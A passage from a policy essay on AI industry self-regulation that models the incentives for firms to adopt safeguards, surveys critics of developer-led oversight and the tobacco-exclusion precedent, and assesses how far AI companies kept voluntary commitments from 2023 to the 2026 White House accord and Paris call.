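A penalty for not adopting changes the payoffs. If the penalty is 1.5, A's payoff from free-riding on B falls from 3 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gets by adopting. If B does not adopt, A gets −1.5 by doing nothing and −1 by adopting. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes adoption the better choice whatever B does. The penalty could be a fine, a lost customer or a higher insurance premium, as long as it costs the firm enough.

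With the penalty in place, both firms adopt, neither pays it, and each gets 2 instead of 0. This is one reason a developer might sincerely ask for a rule that binds both itself and its rivals, although a company that wanted to burden newcomers could make the same request. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He thinks regulation can change what the market rewards and punishes.

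Someone also has to notice when a firm does not adopt. If the group detects only one breach in four, a penalty of 1.5 averages less than 0.4 per breach, which is too little to deter a free-rider. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

#### When the firms meet repeatedly

Members of a standing group expect to deal with one another again. Suppose A and B make the same choice every year, and each adopts until the other fails to, then never adopts again. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value today of receiving 1 next year. A firm with a higher δ cares more about next year, and at δ = 0.9 it cares almost as much about next year as about this one.

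If both firms keep adopting, each gets 2 every year, which is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If both firms keep the agreement, each gets 2 every year, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the weight a firm gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A firm that breaks the agreement gets 3 in the first year and 0 in every later year. It therefore has no reason to break the agreement if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, or equivalently if δ is at least 1/3. Two firms that care even moderately about the future can keep the safeguard in place without a regulator or a fine.

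This depends on quick detection. If B takes two years to find out that A has stopped adopting, A gets 3 in each of those years, worth 3 + 3δ in total. The agreement then holds only if δ² is at least 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.58. Punishment also harms more compliant firms as the group grows. With six members, a firm that drops its safeguard to punish one cheat also withdraws the benefit from the four others that kept the agreement.

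A large prize for getting ahead makes cooperation harder still. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player AI race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for agreements that both players would rationally accept. The same happens here if a firm that free-rides while its rival adopts gains a lead worth an extra 6, raising its payoff from 3 to 9. A one-off penalty would then have to exceed 7, and repeated dealings would sustain adoption only if δ were at least 7/9, or about 0.78. If a firm expects the whole market to go to whichever company first reaches some level of capability, it has little reason to worry about its rivals' retaliation afterwards.

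#### When the safeguard is cheap

If a safeguard costs the firm that adopts it 1 instead of 4, and still gives each firm 3, both firms get 5 when both adopt. If only A adopts, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If neither adopts, both get 0. Whatever B does, A gains 2 by adopting, because its own safeguard brings it 3 and costs 1. The same is true for B, so neither firm needs a penalty or a promise from the other to adopt.

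A firm might still fail to adopt a safeguard because it does not know that the safeguard exists or how to build it cheaply. A group can help with both. If firm A has spent a year learning to detect a certain attack and shows firm B its method, B's cost might fall from 4 to 1. B then adopts the safeguard in its own interest, so A does not have to check.

A firm that already knows about a cheap safeguard will adopt it anyway, so a working group can increase adoption only by spreading knowledge of the safeguard or making it cheaper. Nearly all adoption of an expensive safeguard would be due to the group, but discussion alone will not bring it about.

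### Talking, monitoring and sanctions

A group can solve a problem by talking when each member would want to act once it had the right information. This is often true of warning other companies about a jailbreak. It is also true of agreeing on a common form for incident reports, because the form makes companies' reports easier to compare and no company gains much by using a different one. But if a company's lawyers think that describing a flaw to rivals could expose the company to a lawsuit, the risk of sharing may outweigh the benefit. The Frontier Model Forum tries to reduce that risk through legal protections and limits on how members use shared information.

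A company may gain if only its rivals delay a release, limit the computing power they use for training or pay for much stronger security. A group that wants its members to take these steps therefore needs a way to find out who has complied and a way to penalize breaches.

Amodei believes that competition can sometimes lead companies to adopt safeguards. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and its rivals copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards. In the two-firm example, if better recruits were worth 2 to a firm that adopted the expensive safeguard, it would pay for itself. This is Amodei's account of his own company, and he does not measure the effect.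 It would also work without a standing group. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's success encourages rivals both to copy its safety practices and to build more powerful systems faster.

Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to check compliance with limits on the pace of development. The New Indian Express doubts that anyone can measure the most important quantity, how fast an AI system is improving its successor. Satellites could count the missiles capped by the American and Soviet agreements that Amodei takes as a model, but nobody can count this rate of improvement. Evaluators inside a company would see much more than a satellite could, though only at companies that let them in. They could report a breach but not fine the company or stop a release. Hassabis's plan would eventually include a much stronger sanction,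 exclusion from the American market, but that would require a law.

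## The case against including developers

Most critics of developer membership object that a company helping to write a safety standard has a conflict of interest. It will have to pay to meet the standard, which may bias its judgement on the group's work. These critics accept that companies know more than anyone else about their own models.

### Critics of self-regulation in 2025 and 2026

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, wrote *Slippery slop* just after the White House accord. In it she warned against handing control of AI to "the very same companies and executives" whose haste and financial conflicts had caused the problem. She cites the precedent of Meta, which began setting up ways to oversee itself around 2018. She thinks Meta did so mainly to forestall government scrutiny, and points out that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children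 and teenagers. However, Meta was policing itself alone. In a group, rivals might expose a member that hid such evidence, or they might keep quiet because they were hiding something similar.

Khan also argues that product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies, that state attorneys general can sue them, and that courts can hold their executives personally liable. She wants Congress to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

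A Los Angeles Times columnist argued in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) that AI leaders welcome regulation as long as they design it. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wants lighter regulation and thinks "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Developers' expertise gives them no special claim to decide how much harm is acceptable, because that is not a technical question.

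Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued for public oversight in two articles. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he stressed the need to make AI companies decide in the public interest. After the accord, he objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it left the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

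Civil-society advocates quoted in Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) urged lawmakers to listen to independent experts instead of letting technology billionaires "regulate themselves". Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* criticised the White House's voluntary commitments because academics and civil society had so little part in shaping them, and predicted that companies would break promises that nobody enforced.

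Some critics of self-policing have worked in the industry. Stan lists the former Meta executive Nick Clegg and Bill Gates, who said self-regulation was not enough for AI. It is less clear whether Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, opposes including developers. The Straits Times quotes him only on the danger of the technology, and a person can think AI very dangerous and still want developers to take part.

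Most of these critics object to self-regulation as a substitute for law, which is a narrower objection than one to developer membership. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) that a self-regulatory organisation could be a piece of the system, "but never the entire thing". Khan is also a little unfair to Amodei when she describes his plan as letting companies police themselves, because in June 2026 he had called for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

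A group that worked alongside a strong law would escape much of this criticism, but companies could still control its agenda, promise only what they already do, use outside experts to gain credibility, and gain privileged access to officials. The conditions for capture are present in AI. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, an industry knows more than its regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. In *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* (2019), Hawkins and McCambridge found signs of all four problems in a government partnership with alcohol companies, though they interviewed nobody from the industry.

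### Keeping costly measures off the agenda

Member companies can stop a proposal before it reaches a vote. Suppose an academic member proposes a cap on the computing power that each company may use for training. Two companies reply that this is a matter for governments, the chair sees no chance of agreement, and the group returns to drafting a common test for cyberattacks. Nobody has broken a rule, and the minutes may not record that the group turned the cap down.

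The Frontier Model Forum's workstreams are consistent with this account. None of the five it had by March 2026 was about limiting the pace of development, although the head of one member firm called for such limits six months later. But competition law could also explain why there was no such workstream, since Amodei wants an antitrust waiver before companies coordinate on limits.

The critics' explanation would be much more plausible if the government granted the waiver and companies still refused to discuss the pace of development. It would be less plausible if the group debated a costly limit and the companies either accepted it or published their reasons for refusing. One could also compare the group's agenda with that of a body that studies the same risks without company members, and look for an explanation if a subject is near the top of one agenda but missing from the other.

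### Promising what they already do

A company's representative usually needs approval from colleagues before making a commitment. A lawyer may take only a day to approve a promise that describes what the company already does, but the people responsible for a product will probably object to a promise that would delay it. Members will therefore tend to promise what they already do, even in a group that does not require consensus.

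A high rate of compliance is hard to interpret because members may already have been doing much of what they promised. Suppose a group adopts ten promises, and one member was already keeping eight of them when it joined. A year later it keeps nine. It has kept 90 per cent of its promises, but at most one of them changed its behaviour, and it might have made that change anyway.

The same doubt applies to the White House accord. According to CNA, the companies agreed to announce, by 31 December 2026, a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The minimum standards due that day are the companies' own internal ones, which supports Wheeler's objection. A company that already has a safety team and a board committee could rename them to meet several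 of the deadlines.

Confirming the critics' view would require evidence from before September 2026, such as staff lists or audit contracts, that the companies were already doing what they promised. It would count against that view if a company adopted an expensive practice after joining and similar companies outside the group did not.

A commitment that every company already meets when it signs may still be useful later if it makes a safeguard harder to drop. If members keep the safeguard longer than comparable non-members once competition puts pressure on them to drop it, the commitment was worth having.

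### Using experts for credibility

An academic who joins a working group adds to its credibility. In return, they may get access to unreleased models, research money or a chance to influence a standard. They can lose these benefits if they criticise the companies too strongly. If they resign instead, they lose their influence, and the group can continue with its remaining members.

Experts who do not already depend on companies are also hard to find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research from 2020 that found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for or received money from a big technology company. This is a loose measure of dependence, because a small grant from ten years ago counts the same as a current salary. Still, it shows that a professor appointed to a working group may not be independent of the companies.

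If this mechanism is at work, experts should become less critical of member companies after they join, compared with similar experts who stayed outside. Resignations over ignored advice would also support it if the group did not change afterwards. The critics' argument would be weaker if experts published embarrassing findings and kept their seats, or if the companies gave way when an expert threatened to resign.

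If Beth Barnes of METR became science adviser to the planned standards authority, outsiders could compare what she and METR wrote about its three founding companies before and after her appointment.

Tech Policy Press complains that the voluntary commitments did not involve outsiders, while other critics fear that including outsiders will make a weak group look respectable. These concerns are hard to satisfy together, but giving outsiders votes and the right to publish dissent would partly address both.

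### Regular access to officials

Companies in a standing group that includes government meet officials repeatedly. The officials learn whom to call for a quick answer, and may come to see a problem in the terms the companies use. A small charity that submits one written comment a year does not have the same opportunity to influence them.

The published account of the accord meeting on 3 December 2026 names no academic or civil-society participants. According to CNA, the meeting also covered cryptography, and those present "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The account does not show that anyone consulted an independent cryptographer, who might have agreed with this assessment.

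However, large developers already have plenty of access without a group. TechCentral reports that Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, other AI companies and European officials before he published his proposal for a standards body. In judging a group, the access it gives developers matters only where it adds to what they already have.

Officials' diaries would be the best evidence of whether the critics are right. They would be right if companies met officials more often after joining a working group while other organisations did not, and especially if the companies' wording then appeared in draft rules. If officials who met the companies regularly still imposed measures the companies opposed, the critics' case would be weaker.

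Lawfare recounts that export controls forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Good access to officials did not prevent either action, but the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, which are much easier for a company that officials already know.

### Total exclusion: the tobacco rule

The strictest answer to all four problems is to keep companies out altogether. The best-known example is Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, an international treaty. The article requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. According to WHO, the treaty's members adopted guidelines on how to do this in November 2008.

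WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* advise governments not to let tobacco industry employees sit on any body, including advisory groups, that sets or carries out tobacco-control or public health policy. Officials should meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, in public where possible, and should disclose records of the meetings. They should reject partnerships, voluntary arrangements and any law or policy the industry has helped to draft, and accept no gifts, payments or services from it.

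Under the guidelines, governments should still require tobacco companies to report regularly on production, market share, marketing, revenue and lobbying, and should penalise false or misleading reports. The companies can therefore be required to give evidence to policymakers, but they are not allowed to join them.

The guidelines are weaker than the treaty article because they "encourage" governments to follow them as far as national law allows. But Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Brief Summary of WHO FCTC Articles* (2026) argues that governments must take the guidelines into account when working out what the treaty requires.

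The rule is supported by the guidelines' first principle, which is that the tobacco industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" because tobacco is addictive and causes disease and death. The guidelines' introduction adds a second reason, citing a finding from the industry's own documents that the industry had operated for years "with the express intention of subverting" governments' and WHO's efforts.

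A rule for AI equivalent to Article 5.3 would have stopped the US government from endorsing the White House accord, which is a voluntary arrangement. It would also have kept company employees off the UN panel's working groups, where the Oxford proposal would have allowed up to three per group. The Frontier Model Forum could have continued, since Article 5.3 restricts governments and does not stop companies from meeting, but governments could not have supported the forum as a partner in making policy.

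### Does the reasoning apply to AI?

One reply to the comparison with tobacco companies is that AI developers and the public want many of the same things. WHO's *Tobacco Industry Interference* explains that tobacco, unlike any other legal product, kills up to half its regular users when they use it as the manufacturer directs. A successful anti-smoking policy therefore takes customers away from tobacco companies. Someone who asks an AI model to translate a letter is usually better off, and a developer can make the model harder to misuse without losing that customer. A serious accident could also do the developer great harm.

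AI also differs from tobacco in that developers hold knowledge outsiders lack. A health ministry can learn from its own statistics whether a tax reduces smoking, without help from tobacco companies. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) argues that review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than none. Its writer, who sits on the advisory board of the American nuclear industry's peer-review body, credits that body's success to the experts the industry supplied. An essay in City Journal goes further and calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible AI measures.

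The other answer is that the reasoning applies wherever safety would reduce what a company can sell. A limit on training, a delay of several months or a decision never to release a model could all reduce a developer's revenue. Its interests may then conflict with public safety almost as directly as a tobacco company's. Most conversations with the model do no harm, but that is little comfort if the danger is a rare disaster that would mainly harm other people. Some critics would also dispute that ordinary use is so safe. Khan notes that many people have already sued AI companies and that several judges have allowed claims to proceed past the first stage.

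Engineers can change employers, which also weakens the argument that a group needs developers as members for their knowledge. The writer on nuclear power himself expects AI companies to be reluctant to lend out their best staff, but he thinks enough top engineers are worried about AI to run a review system if it pays them well. If he is right, a group could hire people who know how frontier models work without giving their former employers a seat.

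AI developers do not have a record like that of the tobacco companies, whose own papers documented a deliberate campaign over many years. Khan's evidence about Meta is serious, but it concerns one company's social media products. Supporters of exclusion can reply that the tobacco rule came only after decades of deaths, and that waiting for equally good evidence about AI would repeat the mistake.

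I would therefore apply the tobacco reasoning to particular decisions instead of the whole industry. It is a strong argument for excluding developers from decisions about limits on computing power and the pace of development, but a weak one for excluding them from a warning system for jailbreaks, where every member may gain from taking part. Excluding developers entirely also makes sense only if a government is willing to legislate. A voluntary group without developers could recommend a limit, but no developer would have agreed to follow it.

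### Disclosure, seat caps and separate decisions

The simplest reply to the critics is to make members disclose their interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a paper calling for more evidence in AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice-president for AI research. Readers who knew this might have been more sceptical of that paper's advice.

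Disclosing who employs the directors of the Frontier Model Forum would add little, because this is already well known and does not stop them from voting. Disclosure would do more to address developers' access to officials if officials published whom they met and what they discussed, as the tobacco guidelines recommend.

A cap on company seats would more directly limit companies' control over the agenda. Hassabis proposed a board with a majority of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The experts could put a subject up for discussion even if every company objected. Their independence would depend on who chose them, and AI companies would still fund the body under his plan. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also want civil society represented and a stronger voice for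 users and others whom AI affects. A cap would do less to stop companies from making only easy promises, because an outvoted company could still refuse to make harder ones.

A third approach is to let companies give evidence but not take part in decisions. Engineers from Google or OpenAI would present their test results, answer questions and comment on a draft standard. They would then leave, and members without ties to any developer would decide. The group would still get much of the knowledge that makes supporters want developers as members.

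Companies may be less frank about near misses with people who can penalise them, as the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out. The group could reduce this problem by running two bodies. Engineers would discuss near misses in confidence in the first, which would have no power over releases. The second would make decisions using compulsory reports and outside evaluators. The article on nuclear power similarly separates learning about risks from imposing binding rules. The first body would still have to pass some information to the second, which would miss many of the risks it was meant to control if it never heard about near misses.

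Other writers would keep developers as members but have a government supervise them. According to Lawfare, the Frontier Model Forum lacks the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight of a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA. In American finance, gaps in the work of self-regulatory bodies led Congress in 1975 to expand the Securities and Exchange Commission's power to review and change their rules, according to the Cato Institute.

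Government control has its own risk of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many interests besides the regulated industry could try to influence a central AI regulator. Developers excluded from a working group can also still lobby the officials who sit on it, and excluding them would do little about that lobbying unless the government also limited and published its contacts with them.

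## Do AI developers keep their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have made four main sets of voluntary commitments: to the Biden White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, in the White House accord of September 2026 and in the Paris call of November 2026. Only the 2023 and 2024 commitments are old enough to assess. At the end of 2024, there was public evidence that the companies had done about half of what they promised the White House. A year later, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised. The companies would have done some of this anyway, but it is hard to say how much.

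### Sixteen companies and the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. The companies had made eight promises:

- to test their models by attacking them, which is known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks
- to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy
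- to encourage outsiders to report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated content
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- to research risks to society
- to use AI on major social problems

Most of these promises are too vague to mark as kept or broken, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators using the White House's own wording. For example, they split the promise on risks to society into four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

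Wang and colleagues used only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. This is only moderate agreement, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. The whole team settled the disputed scores by discussion.

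The average score across the 30 indicators was 53.3 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives it as 54. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13.3 per cent.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper elsewhere gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but the companies' individual scores support 17.) Some of those 11 may protect their weights well without disclosing how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Secrecy is harder to justify for outside reporting of flaws, where the average was 34.4 per cent and half the companies scored zero, because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it.

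Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their promises. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2 per cent, but many companies made no image or audio models and so passed automatically. Meta's partnership with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The overall average therefore measures how much relevant activity the companies had made public, and the share of promises they had kept could be higher or lower.

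### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. This is the best statistical evidence so far that members of a standing group behave differently from non-members, but it does not show that membership causes the difference.

The members may already have been more careful when they joined, because the Forum's entry criteria cover some of the things Wang and colleagues scored. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, at 69.0 per cent against 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Six of the seven early signatories were or later became Forum members,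 so it is hard to separate the effect of joining the Forum from whatever made a company sign early. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, but it was a small start-up and so a poor comparison for Google or Microsoft.

Size could also explain part of the gap, because a large company can afford more people to work on safety and write reports. It cannot explain all of it, because OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places with far fewer employees than Apple, which scored 13.3 per cent, or Nvidia, which scored 50 per cent. What a company sells probably matters more. Forum members build frontier models, whereas some of the other signatories mainly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

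The scoring also rewards companies for publishing. Seven of the 30 indicators cover what a company reports to the public, and only three cover how it protects its model weights. A company that described its models thoroughly but guarded them badly would outscore one that did the reverse. Forum members must publish safety guidelines to join, so some of their lead may come from publishing more.

A small part of the 33.7-point gap comes from the scoring method, which gives companies a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Seven companies earned that point, largely because they were in the Forum. This indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap.

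The Forum may still have helped. It has published technical reports partly to help companies meet their voluntary commitments, and these might have led some companies to improve their testing. Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, each scored 66.7 per cent, while the four founders averaged 78.3 per cent. One would expect this gap if companies improved the longer they belonged, but also if the keenest companies had founded the Forum.

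A better study would compare how much members and similar non-members changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta's score rose from 55 to 67 per cent in the year after it joined, while Nvidia's rose from 40 to 50 per cent outside the Forum. Meta would have gained 12 points and Nvidia 10, so membership might explain only 2 points. Researchers would need several such pairs, and would have to check that the two companies in each pair were improving at the same rate before one joined. They would also need evidence from inside the companies, such as auditors' inspections, in case joining the Forum mainly led companies to publish more.

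The change of president in January 2025 offers another way to test the effect of government pressure. After Donald Trump's election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments they had made under Biden. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Wang and colleagues' evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office. Scoring the same companies again on the same indicators would show whether they dropped any practices after the administration that had asked for them left office.

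### The Seoul safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The text, as AGORA reproduces it, lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why.

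01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia later joined the original 16 signatories. An early 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 companies with published frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft. The list gives no publication dates, so some of the 11 may have missed the deadline. In the month of the summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) judged that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, which had published nothing, but also Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks.

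Even so, the deadline probably had some effect. METR's first study of such policies, in August 2024, covered three. There were 12 by late 2025, and companies had announced more than half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Companies acting purely for their own reasons would have had no obvious cause to publish so many around the promised date. However, the European Union was preparing rules that would also ask for such documents, so the Seoul commitments may explain only part of the increase.

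By December 2025 Nvidia had published a framework too, bringing the total to 12 of 20. METR lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

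The eight companies promised to publish a framework, with no exception for those whose models fell behind. Some may think they have no frontier model to write about, because the Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and few companies' models do.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published frameworks, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. The doubts about the White House scores also apply here.

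#### How good the frameworks are

The 12 published frameworks scored low in a study from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

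Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so two people could disagree about whether the same test results showed that a model had exceeded the limit. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often weakened commitments about the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

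These scores should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with much older ones, and they accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also judged what companies had written down. A company might behave more carefully than its framework requires, or ignore the framework when a launch is due.

More encouragingly, a company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its rivals would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices added up to 75 per cent and the median company scored 20 per cent. A standing working group could help companies adopt these practices simply by getting them to talk to each other, because at least one company has already shown that each practice is possible.

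The frameworks less often include the signatories' most demanding Seoul promise, not to develop or deploy a dangerous model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the 12 frameworks contained conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight contained conditions for halting its development. Only the six from Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contained both. By this count, 6 of the 20 signatories had put both parts of the promise into a framework 19 months after the first of them made it.

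Some companies have since weakened their frameworks. Under the Seoul text, companies should publicly explain changes to their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They want every company to publish a change log so that readers can judge whether a revision is a sensible update or backs away from a commitment.

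### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company with the highest-rated framework, made the best-known retreat from a voluntary commitment. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but its rewritten framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

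The company was concerned about competition, an issue Amodei raised again in September 2026 when he called on companies to slow down together. If one developer stops while an equally advanced rival continues, the public will soon face the rival's model anyway.

Critics saw the change as a sign that companies will not pause voluntarily, and Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had warned about this kind of condition. Several companies already measured their risks relative to their competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. If the two leading developers each promise to pause only with a significant lead, and neither has one, neither will pause. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety.

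It is debatable whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment. The promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds has no exception for companies with strong rivals. But the Seoul text says that companies' approaches to all eight numbered commitments "may evolve", including the fourth, which contains this promise. A company can therefore withdraw the most important part of the commitments and still claim to have followed the text, as long as it explains itself publicly.

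Anthropic could still pause without the pledge. OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model in September 2026 over safety concerns, so a developer may hold back when the danger seems serious enough. Dropping the pledge was also more honest than keeping it on the website and quietly ignoring it. But a pledge to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic gave this one up because it might have become expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's entry criteria did not prevent this, because they do not require members to keep any particular promise about when they will stop.

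### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord's six signatories committed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which covers the controls in the most detail. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems.

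The text mentions no penalty, although Trump called the accord "morally binding".

On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, which CNA reported.

| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for introducing controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
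| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord much easier to check than the 2023 commitments, most of which had no deadline. A company will either have hired an auditor by December 31 or not. But the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor to inspect training runs for six months, and another by hiring one to review its paperwork for two weeks.

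How much of this is new probably differs by company. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. But most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read in 2025 gave internal auditors no role, and only Anthropic's described anything like an executive risk officer in detail. An internal team with real authority would therefore be a change for some of the other signatories, unless they had all made such arrangements without writing them down. Their 2025 frameworks are a useful baseline because the companies wrote them before anyone had proposed the accord.

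The four commitments are the same for all six companies, even though Nvidia mainly sells chips. Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments for a similar reason. Commitments written to fit every company tend to be general, so each company decides what they mean in its own case.

### The Paris call of November 2026

Ten AI companies signed the Paris call on 9 November 2026: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Haber, *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi*, 2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands also signed, as did four civil-society organisations, including SaferAI, which had given Cohere's framework its score of 8 per cent.

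The Paris call covers more than the accord. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, to build ways to shut them down and to strengthen internal oversight. All the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public collection. The governments also promised measures of their own, including confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm.

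The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A company that has done nothing by the end of 2027 could still say it was working on its promises.

Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not. BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments did not sign either. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks without signing, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The call remains open to new signatories, so not having signed is not necessarily a refusal. However, Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

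Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so membership does not explain who signed.

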